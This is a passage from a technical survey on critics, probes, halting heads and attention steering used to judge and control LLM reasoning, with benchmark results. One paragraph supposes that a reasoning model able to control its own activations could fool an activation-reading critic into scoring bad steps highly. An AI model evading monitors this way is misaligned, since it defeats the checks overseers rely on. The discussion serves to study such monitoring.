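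*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that as models learned to solve problems, they became better at judging their own final answers but could become worse at judging their full reasoning. For instance, a critic may approve a model's plan to write exactly three bullet points and overlook that the output has four. Models trained to use tools over many turns were the best judges of reasoning. Using one model as both reasoner and critic also risks shared errors, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the reasoner's blind spots.

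### An error signal already in the model

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a critic that ordinary training had already produced. They inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. The models often made a hidden correction, meaning that their reasoning ended with a wrong result but their final answer was right. On GSM8K problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made more open corrections (42.7%) and fewer hidden ones (20.1%).

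Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it persisted on newly created problems. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again.

Hidden corrections were much rarer for the models' own mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong result in 17.5% of its ordinary GSM8K traces, and gave the right final answer in only about one in nine of those. A model's own mistakes are the ones a critic most needs to catch, but they tend to occur on problems the model finds hard, so the two situations are not equivalent.

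To isolate the signal, Phan and colleagues ran a model twice on each of 1,000 questions. Both runs ended in the right answer, but one followed sound reasoning and the other followed reasoning with an inserted error. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer and subtracted one from the other:

v = average(h_with error − h_without error)

The vector v is called the critique vector. When it was converted into scores for the model's vocabulary, the highest-scoring words included "Wait", "However", "Nope" and "wrongly".

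Adding αv to the model's hidden states at one layer as it generated text strengthened the signal when α was 1 and weakened it when α was −1. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the stronger signal and fell to just above 50% with the weaker one. On ProcessBench, strengthening the signal raised the share of errors the models caught by about 5 percentage points, although Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions.

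The gains on ordinary problems were small or absent. The 32-billion-parameter model solved one more problem on AIME 2024, raising its score from 63.3% to 66.7%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 93.0% to 92.8% on MATH. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic errors helps little when a model fails for lack of knowledge. Adding the same vector everywhere can also lead a model to revise correct work.

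The critique vector resembles the strictness direction that Zhou and colleagues found in verifiers, since both change how readily a model reports errors. Steering along a correctness probe's direction is a different intervention, which did not consistently raise accuracy in work that Subhnil and colleagues cite.

A developer might try to turn the vector into a critic by measuring how strongly it appears in the hidden states after each step. The evidence that this would work is indirect. Linear probes distinguished runs with inserted errors from runs without them almost perfectly, but they used an average over the whole final answer. By then the model had finished its reasoning, so the result does not show that the signal appears when the model writes the wrong step.

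### What a model can report about its own activity

If a model could report its internal signals accurately, a program could prompt it for a score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, using a method based on neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

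In one study, researchers gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They measured each model's activations along a chosen direction and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the result. The model then saw labelled examples and had to predict the label of a new sentence, which meant predicting its own activations.

One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Models predicted the labels better with more examples. They did best on the moral direction, and better on components with large variation than on those with little. An ideal observer with full access to the activations would still have done significantly better, and the models could report only a small part of their internal activity.

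Li and colleagues also asked the models to produce the activations that went with a given label. The models had some success, especially when they could write their own sentence. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the models could still shift their activations, but much less.

The study by Li and colleagues did not test reasoning steps. A model might be able to report an error signal that is strong and has a clear meaning, while only a probe might detect a weak one. The results might also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned from the examples that 1 means "moral" and judged the new sentence by its content. Li and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

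A reasoning model that can control its own activations could undermine a critic that reads them. In some tests, Llama-3.1-70B pushed its activations beyond their usual range along a direction associated with morality. If a model could do the same with a correctness signal, it might receive high scores for bad steps.

### The trade-offs of reading internal states

The clearest benefit of sharing the network is speed, since the critic does not have to process the text again. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that a detector that uses hidden states to identify false statements increased the time per token from 24.1 to 24.4 milliseconds and used 18.4 MB of extra memory. A separate text checker doubled the time and used 1,740 MB. Those tests covered question answering and dialogue, but the savings should be similar for reasoning because the model has already computed the hidden states.

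Internal states can also contain information that the text lacks. When a model silently corrects an error, a critic that reads only the reasoning would predict that the final answer is wrong. It is less clear how much this extra information helps in ordinary use, because the text classifier performed almost as well as the probe in the tests by Subhnil and colleagues.

The main drawback is that each critic works with only one reasoning model. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a small step scorer that needed a separate version for each of three models, whose hidden states contain 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers. Each version learned from 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces. Even models with hidden states of the same size would normally need separate critics, because training gives the numbers different meanings in each model.

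Probes also transfer poorly between subjects. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on GSM8K or MATH to logic puzzles, the AUROC was only 0.56 or 0.63. Probes trained on logic puzzles did better on GSM8K and MATH, at 0.74 to 0.81. Transfer hurt the predicted probabilities more than the rankings. On AIME, probes trained on other datasets had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for one trained on earlier AIME problems. A likely reason is that most intermediate answers in GSM8K and MATH were right, while only about 35% were right in AIME. A fixed threshold for accepting a step could therefore let through far too many wrong steps on harder problems.

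*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found similar limits across 25 tasks. Probes trained on one task to detect whether reasoning was recovering or had failed did better than chance on nearly all other tasks, but not by much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the two tasks were of the same type and 0.65 when they were of different types. Transfer from arithmetic to other types was weakest, at 0.55 to 0.60, which is a problem for critics trained mainly on mathematics.

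A person cannot check a score that comes without reasons. If a probe gave Step 3 a score of 0.2, it might have detected the wrong percentage or responded to a feature that often accompanies mistakes, such as hesitant wording. A written critique is easier to check because a reader can redo the calculation. But Zhou and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that the written reason may not be what produced the verdict.

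## Using the scores to decide how much to compute

A critic's score changes the answer only if something acts on it. For example, the score can determine how long the reasoner works. Longer reasoning often helps, but it takes time and costs money, and a model that has reached the right answer sometimes abandons it later.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this decision a general form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing. For a reasoner that could stop and answer at any point, the rule is

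value of computation = expected success after computing − success now − cost

where success is the probability that the answer is right, and the cost is in the same units. The reasoner should continue only if the result is positive.

Suppose an answer given now would be right with probability 0.80, and 500 more tokens would raise this to 0.83 on average. With a penalty of 0.01 per 100 tokens, the value of continuing is 0.83 − 0.80 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the language model should stop, even though more work would improve its answer on average. If the penalty were a fifth as large, the value would be +0.02 and the model should continue.

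*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, gives two reasons not to compute. The computation may take more time than its benefit justifies, or it may be unable to change anything. If the reasoner had reached $9 in the pens problem and would keep that answer whatever its next check showed, the check would be worthless, even if it made a critic more confident.

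The rule needs estimates of the chance of success if the reasoner answers now and if it works longer. A value score estimates only the chance if it works longer, because value assumes that the reasoner continues. The correctness probes described earlier estimate only the chance if it answers now, so stopping whenever a probe exceeds a fixed threshold treats all answers scored at 0.80 alike, whether or not more work would improve them.

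A program that looks only one block of tokens ahead can also stop the reasoner too early. If a second block of 500 tokens would complete a check and raise the chance of success from 0.83 to 0.95, the two blocks together would gain 0.15 for a compute penalty of 0.10. The program would stop the reasoner before the second block.

### What a score can trigger

Besides stopping or continuing, the reasoner can redo a step, branch into several versions, or switch to a different strategy. The table compares these options after the wrong Step 3 of the pens problem, using the earlier values where they apply and invented figures elsewhere.

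| Action after Step 3 | Chance of a right answer | Extra tokens | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer now | 0.05 | 10 | 0.049 |
| Continue | 0.20 | 40 | 0.196 |
| Redo Step 3 and finish | 0.90 | 60 | 0.894 |
| Branch: finish twice from Step 2, keep the better solution | 0.99 | 120 | 0.978 |
| Switch: start again with another method | 0.70 | 100 | 0.690 |

Redoing the step restores the value to 0.90, its level after Step 2, provided the reasoner does not repeat its mistake. Branching succeeds more often here, but only if the critic always recognises the right solution. If the critic chose at random, branching would also succeed 90% of the time but would use twice as many tokens as redoing the step. Switching methods makes sense when the current method is poor, because redoing a step would only restore a low value.

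Each action also needs different information. To stop, a program needs an estimate for the current answer. To redo a step, it must know which step is wrong, and to branch, it must rank the alternatives. To switch, it may need a diagnosis of the kind Minsky's Critics were meant to give.

A critic doesn't have to be very accurate for redoing steps to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the reasoner gets Step 3 wrong one time in eight, its value is 0.20 after the wrong step, and it always succeeds after the right one. Redoing a wrong step therefore raises the value by 0.70 on average, while redoing a right one lowers it by 0.10. Counting the extra tokens, redoing a step is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 13%, slightly more than the error rate of a fresh attempt. Nearly half of the steps that Xu and colleagues' critic flagged were wrong, which would be well above that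 threshold. The calculation doesn't hold if a fresh attempt tends to repeat the mistake.

### Halting heads inside a network

Some networks contain a halting head, a small component that determines when to stop computing. The clearest examples come from networks that reason in their hidden states without writing out steps. These networks repeat the same layers several times, and the head scores the current state after each pass.

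Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network of this kind with 27 million parameters for Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles. It has a fast module for detailed computation and a slow one that updates less often and guides it. After each pass, a "Q-head" reads the slow module's hidden state and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Their training targets are

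halt target = 1 if the current answer is right, otherwise 0

continue target = the higher of the two numbers after the next pass

If the current Sudoku grid is wrong, the halt target is 0. If the head gives 0.7 for halting and 0.6 for continuing after the next pass, the continue target is 0.7. The network stops when the halt score is higher than the continue score, or when it reaches a fixed limit on passes. During training, a program sometimes forces extra passes so that the head can learn what effect they have.

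These two numbers correspond to the two estimates in the value-of-computation rule. The rule also accounts for the time that computation takes, but training does not penalize extra passes. The head is therefore trained to continue until it predicts no further improvement, even when the next improvement would be too small to justify the time.

On a large set of hard Sudoku puzzles, the network with the Q-head was about as accurate as one that always ran the maximum number of passes, but used far fewer on average. Raising the maximum improved accuracy on Sudoku but had little effect on the grid puzzles, most of which need only a few transformations.

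The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor with 7 million parameters, has a simpler Q-head that predicts only whether the current answer is right. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) explains that the head saves computation during training by ending work on puzzles the model has already solved. The trained model doesn't use the head and always runs all its passes to maximize the chance of a correct answer.

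Sghaier and colleagues put the neglected Q-head to better use by running the model 100 times on each puzzle, with random noise added to its hidden state, and keeping the answer with the highest Q-head score. On a benchmark of pencil puzzles, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 89.8%. Using the same amount of computation for a single run with 100 times as many passes raised it only to 69.4%. Combining the 100 noisy runs with three times the usual number of passes gave 91.2%. The test set had only about 50 puzzles, but these gains are large.

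More passes helped so little because failed runs tended to get stuck. On one puzzle that the model normally failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed near the same wrong answer and 8 reached the right one. Choosing the most common answer would have failed there, so success depended on the head picking out one of the 8 correct runs. On a separate set of puzzles, choosing by the head gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for choosing the most common answer. Perfect selection from the same runs would have given 96.0%.

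This head had learned from the same types of puzzle, each with a definite solution. Probes on language models have generally been less accurate, but the lesson about allocating compute may carry over. A low score can mean that the model should try again from a different starting point, and a halting head that can only stop or continue cannot trigger a restart.

### Predicting whether more computation will help

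Further computation is wasted on a wrong answer if the model lacks the knowledge to correct it. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a halting head to predict directly whether more computation would improve the answer.

They took pretrained Qwen3 language models and repeated three of the middle layers, so that a question could pass through them several times before the model answered. They also let each repeated layer attend to its own earlier states. During training, a program computed the loss on the correct answer, Lₜ, after different numbers of loops. The target for the head was

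continue if the lowest loss at any greater depth < Lₜ − δ

where δ is a small margin. This is close to the value of computation, with the margin in place of the cost. The target also looks beyond the next loop, so a gain that takes several loops still counts.

The main comparison tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 2,400 mathematics questions from the MathQA benchmark. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

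| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Always two loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Always eight loops | 53.6% | 8.00 |
| Always sixteen loops | 47.5% | 16.00 |
| Penalty on extra loops (two older methods) | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Stop when confident | 54.1% | 5.63 |
| Continue if the current answer is wrong | 55.7% | 2.12 |
| Continue if more loops would help (RecurTrace) | 56.9% | 2.04 |

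RecurTrace beat the best fixed depth by 2.2 points with almost the same computation. It also did slightly better than a head trained to detect whether the current answer was wrong, which supports training on improvement instead of correctness.

However, most of the benefit of looping came from a simple rule that Wang, Feng and colleagues set, requiring at least two loops. With this rule, 97.3% of questions stopped at two. Without it, the head mostly stopped after one. It sent only about 65 questions deeper, of which 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The head was usually right when it continued, but it missed many chances to correct an answer. Choosing a successful depth for every question that had one would have given 61.0% accuracy.

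The older methods in the table, ACT and PonderNet, penalized computation in a way that made them always stop after one loop. Few questions benefited from extra loops, so the general pressure to stop early outweighed the gains. Both methods were designed for networks trained with halting from the start, though, and might do better in that setting.

Before the answer begins, the RecurTrace head determines how deeply to process the question. Its results therefore don't show whether a similar head could determine, after Step 3, that a language model should write another step.

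### A second model that gives advice

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to regulate a reasoning model's written reasoning in three stages, without changing that model's weights.

Before the reasoner starts, the second model lists the known facts, the goal and the constraints. It rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and the rating determines the strategy and the maximum number of steps. For the pens problem, it might list the pack size, the price and the discount, and allow only a few steps.

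While the reasoner writes, a program counts certain words in each chunk of text. Frequent use of words such as "let" and "assume" prompts a check for factual errors, including wrong calculations and misapplied theorems. Frequent use of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" prompts a check for poor strategy, such as going in circles or changing approach too often. If too many chunks pass without a check, the program triggers both kinds.

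When the second model confirms an error, it writes advice that describes the error and suggests a correction. The program inserts this advice into the trace by forcing the reasoner to produce those exact tokens. When the step budget runs out, the program inserts a sentence that ends the reasoning and asks for the final answer.

On three mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter reasoner rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and it wrote about a third less text. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.2%, with 28% less text. The advice and the step budget could both have contributed, and the averages do not separate their effects.

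Counting words is a crude way to monitor reasoning. The wrong Step 3, "25% of 12 is 4", contains none of the example words above, so probably only a routine check would catch it, and by then the reasoner might have built on the error. The inserted advice also leaves the faulty text in place. Given what Cheng and colleagues found about wrong drafts, replacing the step might work better than commenting on it.

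### Learning when to intervene

*MetaCtrl*, published in September 2026, replaces such fixed triggers with a learned policy. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to read a reasoner's trace as it develops. At the end of a paragraph, the controller chooses one of four actions:

- **Continue:** add nothing.
- **Fast think:** ask for only the essential derivation, without repetition.
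- **Skip think:** ask the reasoner to go to the answer with as little further reasoning as possible.
- **Stop think:** tell the reasoner that it has done enough and should state its conclusion.

Except for "continue", each action adds a short sentence to the reasoner's context. The controller never suggests a solution or points out an error.

For each training problem, the controller guided eight traces. Each one received the reward

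R = 1 + 0.5e if the answer was right, and −1 if it was wrong

with

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

Here L is the length of the trace, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest lengths among the correct traces for that problem. If three correct traces had 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their rewards would be 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong trace would get −1, regardless of its length. Training makes the actions in traces with above-average rewards more likely.

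This reward can favor a shorter trace even when it is less likely to be correct. Suppose a trace of the longest correct length succeeds with probability p and one of the shortest correct length succeeds with probability q. Their expected rewards are 2p − 1 and 2.5q − 1, which are equal when q = 0.8p. The controller could therefore increase its expected reward by shortening a trace even if the chance of success fell from 80% to 65%. The penalty for wrong answers discourages careless stopping but does not rule out this trade-off.

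Accuracy usually rose. Wen and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training gained an average of 4.7 points across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, while producing 53.3% less text. The table compares it on four of the benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter reasoner that was not used in training. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

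| Test | 7B alone | 7B with MetaCtrl | 32B alone | 32B with MetaCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 45.0% | 48.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8% | 42.4% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Average | 53.3% | 59.0% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| Reduction in text | | 47.3% | | 45.6% |

The controller nearly halved the text the 32B reasoner generated and left its average accuracy almost unchanged. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 32B reasoner lost the equivalent of one problem on AIME and the 7B reasoner gained the equivalent of two.

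The AIME gain also depended on the exact reward values. Wen and colleagues tried four other sets, and the 7B reasoner scored between 30.7% and 44.0%, below its 50.0% without a controller. Doubling the bonus for short traces gave the lowest score, so the controller can reduce accuracy if the reward favors short traces too strongly.

Part of the large gain on GPQA may come from interrupting long, repetitive traces rather than from good judgement. The reasoner always chose its most likely next token, which can lead models to repeat themselves. Four of five general-purpose language models used as controllers without training also raised the 7B reasoner's GPQA score, to between 38% and 41%, but lowered its scores on MATH-500 and AIME.

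Training still clearly changed the controller's decisions. Before training, it chose "fast think" 86.9% of the time on the hardest MATH-500 problems and "continue" 0.6% of the time. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2% of the time on those problems. On the easiest problems, the trained controller chose "continue" less often (65.8%) and "stop think" more often (15.0%, compared with 5.0% on the hardest).

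Running the second model took less time than it saved. With both models on one accelerator chip, the average time per GPQA question fell from 81 to 22 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoner. Across two reasoners and three benchmarks, the average reduction was 57%.

### Whether control needs an explicit score

MetaCtrl learns directly which action to take, without producing step scores. Any estimate of correctness or value remains implicit in the actions it selects. A system can therefore regulate the length of its reasoning without first getting a score from a critic.

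An explicit score has other advantages. A developer with separate estimates of success now and success later could change the penalty on tokens without retraining, for example to use more of them on a medical question than on a casual one. MetaCtrl learned its penalty during training, so changing it would probably mean training again. A person can also test whether answers scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, which isn't possible with an output like "skip think". The same scores could also be used in search, in logs or as training rewards.

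The experiment also tests only some of the actions a critic might control. All of MetaCtrl's interventions shorten the reasoning, and none identifies a mistake. When Wen and colleagues added a "check" action, the 7B reasoner wrote more text on every benchmark, and its AIME score fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. A controller may not be able to learn when checking is useful from a reward based only on the final answer and the length. Redoing a step or choosing between branches requires more specific information, which a score or a written critique can provide.

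### Redoing a rejected step

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) tested step-by-step correction on questions that require facts from several passages. Each step has to state one relation between two things, such as "this film was directed by that person", which makes it easy to compare with the passages.

A separate 8-billion-parameter verifier checks each step before the reasoner moves on. It gives a verdict, a diagnosis of any error and guidance on fixing it. If it rejects the step, the reasoner rewrites it, up to three times. This keeps the faulty step out of the trace that later reasoning builds on.

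The table shows average accuracy over three benchmarks for each of five reasoners.

| Reasoner | No checks | Checks its own steps | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

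The verifier raised average accuracy by almost nine points. Having the reasoners check their own steps helped Llama but harmed the other four, perhaps because those models rejected sound steps or accepted their own errors.

Part of the verifier's advantage came from its training. It was trained on 11,500 examples based on the same three benchmarks, with labels from a much larger model, while the reasoners had no such training. With the verifier, all five reasoners scored between 84% and 87%, despite starting up to 14 points apart. The verifier may therefore have supplied some of the reasoning. Kwon and colleagues also removed questions whose evidence they could not verify, which probably favoured a method that checks every step against the evidence.

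Another experiment compared different kinds of feedback. Llama's accuracy was 77.9% when the feedback only diagnosed the error and 85.4% when it only explained how to correct it, the same as with both. The results for Gemma and Qwen3 8B were similar but less pronounced. Telling a reasoner that Step 3 is wrong may help less than telling it to recalculate a quarter of 12, and a score alone gives it even less information than a diagnosis.

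### Searching with step scores

Step scores can also direct work across many solutions. PRISM, a search algorithm from 2026, starts with ten solutions to a problem and improves them over five rounds. The same language model writes the solutions, scores their steps and revises them. In each round, the program combines a solution's step judgements into a score s between 0 and 1 and converts it into a weight,

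w = s^(1/0.8)

It then calculates the effective number of solutions,

(Σw)² / Σw²

This number equals ten if all the weights are the same and falls towards one as a single solution dominates. If two solutions scored 0.9 and the other eight scored 0.05, it would be about 2.4. When it falls below five, the program copies the stronger solutions and drops weaker ones. A limit on copies prevents one solution from taking over.

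Next, the model revises each solution using the step feedback. The program always accepts a revision that scores at least as high as the original. If the score falls from s to s′, it accepts the revision with probability (s′/s)^(1/0.8), so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 42% chance of acceptance. This allows some solutions to get worse before they get better. At the end, the program adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

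The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b, averaged over three runs. HMMT is a mathematics competition. Recursive Self-Aggregation also improves a group of solutions over several rounds, but it does so by combining them, without using step scores.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
| Ten solutions, majority voting | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
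| Ten solutions, answers ranked by step scores | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, then voting | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

Using the step scores only to choose among the original ten solutions made almost no difference. The large gains came from revising the solutions, and Recursive Self-Aggregation achieved most of those gains without step scores and with less compute. PRISM did better on two of the three tests, by less than three points each time. The scores therefore seem to help revision, but much less than the comparison with a single solution suggests.

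Much of PRISM's extra computation comes from repeatedly revising and checking solutions. With ten solutions of 20 steps each, a critic that writes out a check for every step writes 200 checks per round. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a way to reduce this kind of computation during a search. A score that takes little compute ranks the possible next steps, and the program then does more verification on choices that look uncertain and less on those that look clear.

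In *GICA*, Amiri and colleagues treat the choice of checks as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly decides which uncertain option to test next. Many solutions contain related steps, so one check can also inform the scores of other solutions. The aim is to find the best few solutions with as few checks as possible. This applies the value of computation to the critic itself, since a check is worth running only if it could change which solutions the program keeps.

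On three mathematics benchmarks, GICA was as accurate as checking every step. It made 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and ran 4.5 times faster than competing bandit methods. Those methods already skip some checks, so the figures do not measure the saving over checking every step.

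## Using the scores to change attention

Stopping, redoing and branching all act on the reasoner from outside. A critic's score could also act inside the network and change how the reasoner uses its earlier steps, without adding or removing any text.

As before, an attention head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors vⱼ under its attention weights wⱼ:

a = Σ wⱼvⱼ

A program can change either side of this equation, and researchers call both changes "attention steering". Changing the weights wⱼ affects which earlier steps the head reads, but the output is still a mixture of what the earlier tokens contain. Changing the output a directly affects what the head passes on to the rest of the network, and the new output can be a vector that no such mixture would give.

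### Lowering the weight on a doubtful step

Suppose the reasoner is about to write Step 4 of the pens problem and, for simplicity, that each part of the text is one token. An attention head gives a score of 2 to Step 3, which contains the wrong 4, and 1 each to Step 2 and the question. If a critic rates Step 3 as probably wrong, a program can add a bias of −2 to Step 3's attention score before the softmax.

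| | Step 3 | Step 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights without a bias | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Weights with −2 on Step 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Weights with −2 on Step 2 by mistake | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The head now attends mostly to Step 2 and the question, which contain the 12 and the 25% that the reasoner needs to recalculate the discount. A bias of minus infinity would hide Step 3 completely, much like deleting it from the KV cache. With the modulation vector described earlier from Ortega's *Affective Latent Modulation in Transformers*, the model would learn such biases itself.

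The last row shows what happens when the critic penalises Step 2, which is sound. The weight taken from one step goes to the others in proportion to the weight they already have, so the head puts even more weight on Step 3, which is wrong. The critic therefore has to identify the faulty step before the reasoner writes Step 4.

Even a correct penalty does not supply the missing number. To write "12 − 3", the reasoner has to calculate 3 without writing it down, or go back and redo the step. Some attention heads may also need to read a wrong step to correct it. Phan and colleagues found that models could recover from planted errors even when the question was hidden, which suggests they used the faulty reasoning.

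### The closest tests

No published experiment appears to have used a critic's scores for a reasoner's own steps to set its attention weights. The nearest one scores answers from other models. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, had a central model read the answers of six advisor models before giving its own. A statistical model estimated the probability p that each advisor's answer was right. It used the central model's hidden states and a record of which earlier answers had proved correct. Every token in an advisor's answer then received the bias

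γ log(p / p_max)

where p_max is the probability for the most trusted advisor and γ sets the strength. The same formula could turn step scores into biases. With scores of 0.95 for Step 2 and 0.30 for Step 3, and γ = 1, the bias on Step 3 would be −1.15.

Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent but wrong answers. On the harder benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% without advice. As the share of misleading advice rose from 0% to 100%, its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.6% with ordinary attention to the advisors, but only from 76.1% to 68.6% with the full system.

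The biases made the model much less sensitive to bad advice, but when most of the advice was misleading, accuracy still dropped below the score without advice. The formula compares advisors only with each other, so the best of six bad advisors keeps its full weight. For the same reason, a critic that scored every step 0.2 would leave attention unchanged.

The full system avoids this problem by also estimating whether advice is worth reading at all:

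expected accuracy with advice = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

Here T is the trust in the best advisor, ρ is the central model's accuracy with reliable advice, κ is its accuracy alone, and δ is the accuracy it loses to bad advice. If ρ is 0.9, κ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, the model should read the advice only when T is at least 0.5. When all the advice was misleading, Qwen3-14B consulted it on only 21% of the harder questions. A reasoner with biased attention might similarly need to be able to abandon its trace and start again.

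In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) score the reasoner's own steps by the model's confidence, and steer its attention more strongly as confidence falls. The model alternates between planning a step and carrying it out, while a program steers its attention towards the question and the current plan. Confidence is the harmonic mean of the token probabilities, which a single unlikely token can pull down sharply. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

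With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.4% to 50.2%. Part of the gain may come from the new format, since the baseline did not alternate between plans and actions. The method also never reduces attention to a bad step. If the model wrote "25% of 12 is 4" with high confidence, the steering would be weak when it was needed.

A third experiment used no critic, but it shows how much the choice of heads and bias matters. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) tested an intervention on puzzles that list numbered rules. In selected heads, the intervention strengthened the link between each rule's label and its text and blocked links from the label to other rules, but only while the model processed the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 600 puzzles rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, or 17 more correct answers,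 while Phi-4 did not improve on the same puzzles.

The method normally changed 7% to 20% of the heads, mainly those that hold or copy information. Changing heads that spread information to many later tokens sometimes gave larger gains but was more likely to make the model worse. Nguyen and colleagues also scaled the bias to each head's typical scores, because a large constant bias could reduce accuracy. A bias of −2 has a large effect when a head's scores are 2, 1 and 1, but almost none when they are 20, 10 and 10. A critic that controls attention would therefore need a rule for converting its score into a suitable bias for each head.

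### Correcting a head's output

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) corrects the outputs of a few attention heads without changing the weights. Its method, MAGS, measures how far a head's output has moved in directions typical of wrong solutions, and corrects it only when it has moved too far.

The first stage finds those directions. The model writes up to eight solutions to each training problem, and the researchers keep only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head, they average the outputs over all tokens of the right solutions and over all tokens of the wrong ones, then subtract:

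difference for problem i = average(wrong) − average(right)

Comparing solutions to the same problem removes most of the effect of its topic or difficulty. Singular value decomposition then finds the k directions that account for most of these differences across problems. These directions span the error subspace, and the researchers store them as the rows of a matrix B. They also store μ, the head's average output over all the correct solutions.

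While the model writes a new solution, a program computes a proximity score at each token:

d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

This is the squared distance between the head's current output a and the average μ, counting only movement within the error subspace. The program acts if d exceeds a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the scores at tokens in right solutions. It then replaces the output with

a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

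The term BᵀB(a − μ) is the projection, the part of the movement that lies in the error subspace. With α = 1, the program removes all of it and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

For example, a head's output might have two numbers, with μ = (1, 1) and a single error direction along the first number. An output of (4, 3) differs from μ by (3, 2), so its proximity score is 3² = 9. With a threshold of 4, the program corrects the output to (1, 3). The second number stays at 3 because it does not lie along the error direction.

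The proximity score works as a simple critic that rates every token, but its training labels cover only final answers, so correct steps in a wrong solution count towards the "wrong" average. Li and colleagues tested the score by using its highest value in a solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. Only some heads reached an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and the test doesn't show that the score rises at the step containing the error. The threshold also guarantees some false alarms: if it were the 95th percentile, about 5% of the tokens in right solutions would trigger a correction in each monitored head.

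Correcting an output also changes attention indirectly. Later layers compute their keys and values from the corrected state, and later tokens attend to these through the KV cache. In two problems that Li and colleagues examined, certain tokens received more attention throughout the rest of the solution after a correction.

### Results with MAGS

The table compares MAGS with two methods that apply a fixed change throughout. Inference-Time Intervention adds the same vector to the outputs of chosen heads, and Angular Steering rotates the model's activations by a fixed angle. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

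| Model and test | Unsteered | Inference-Time Intervention | Angular Steering | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
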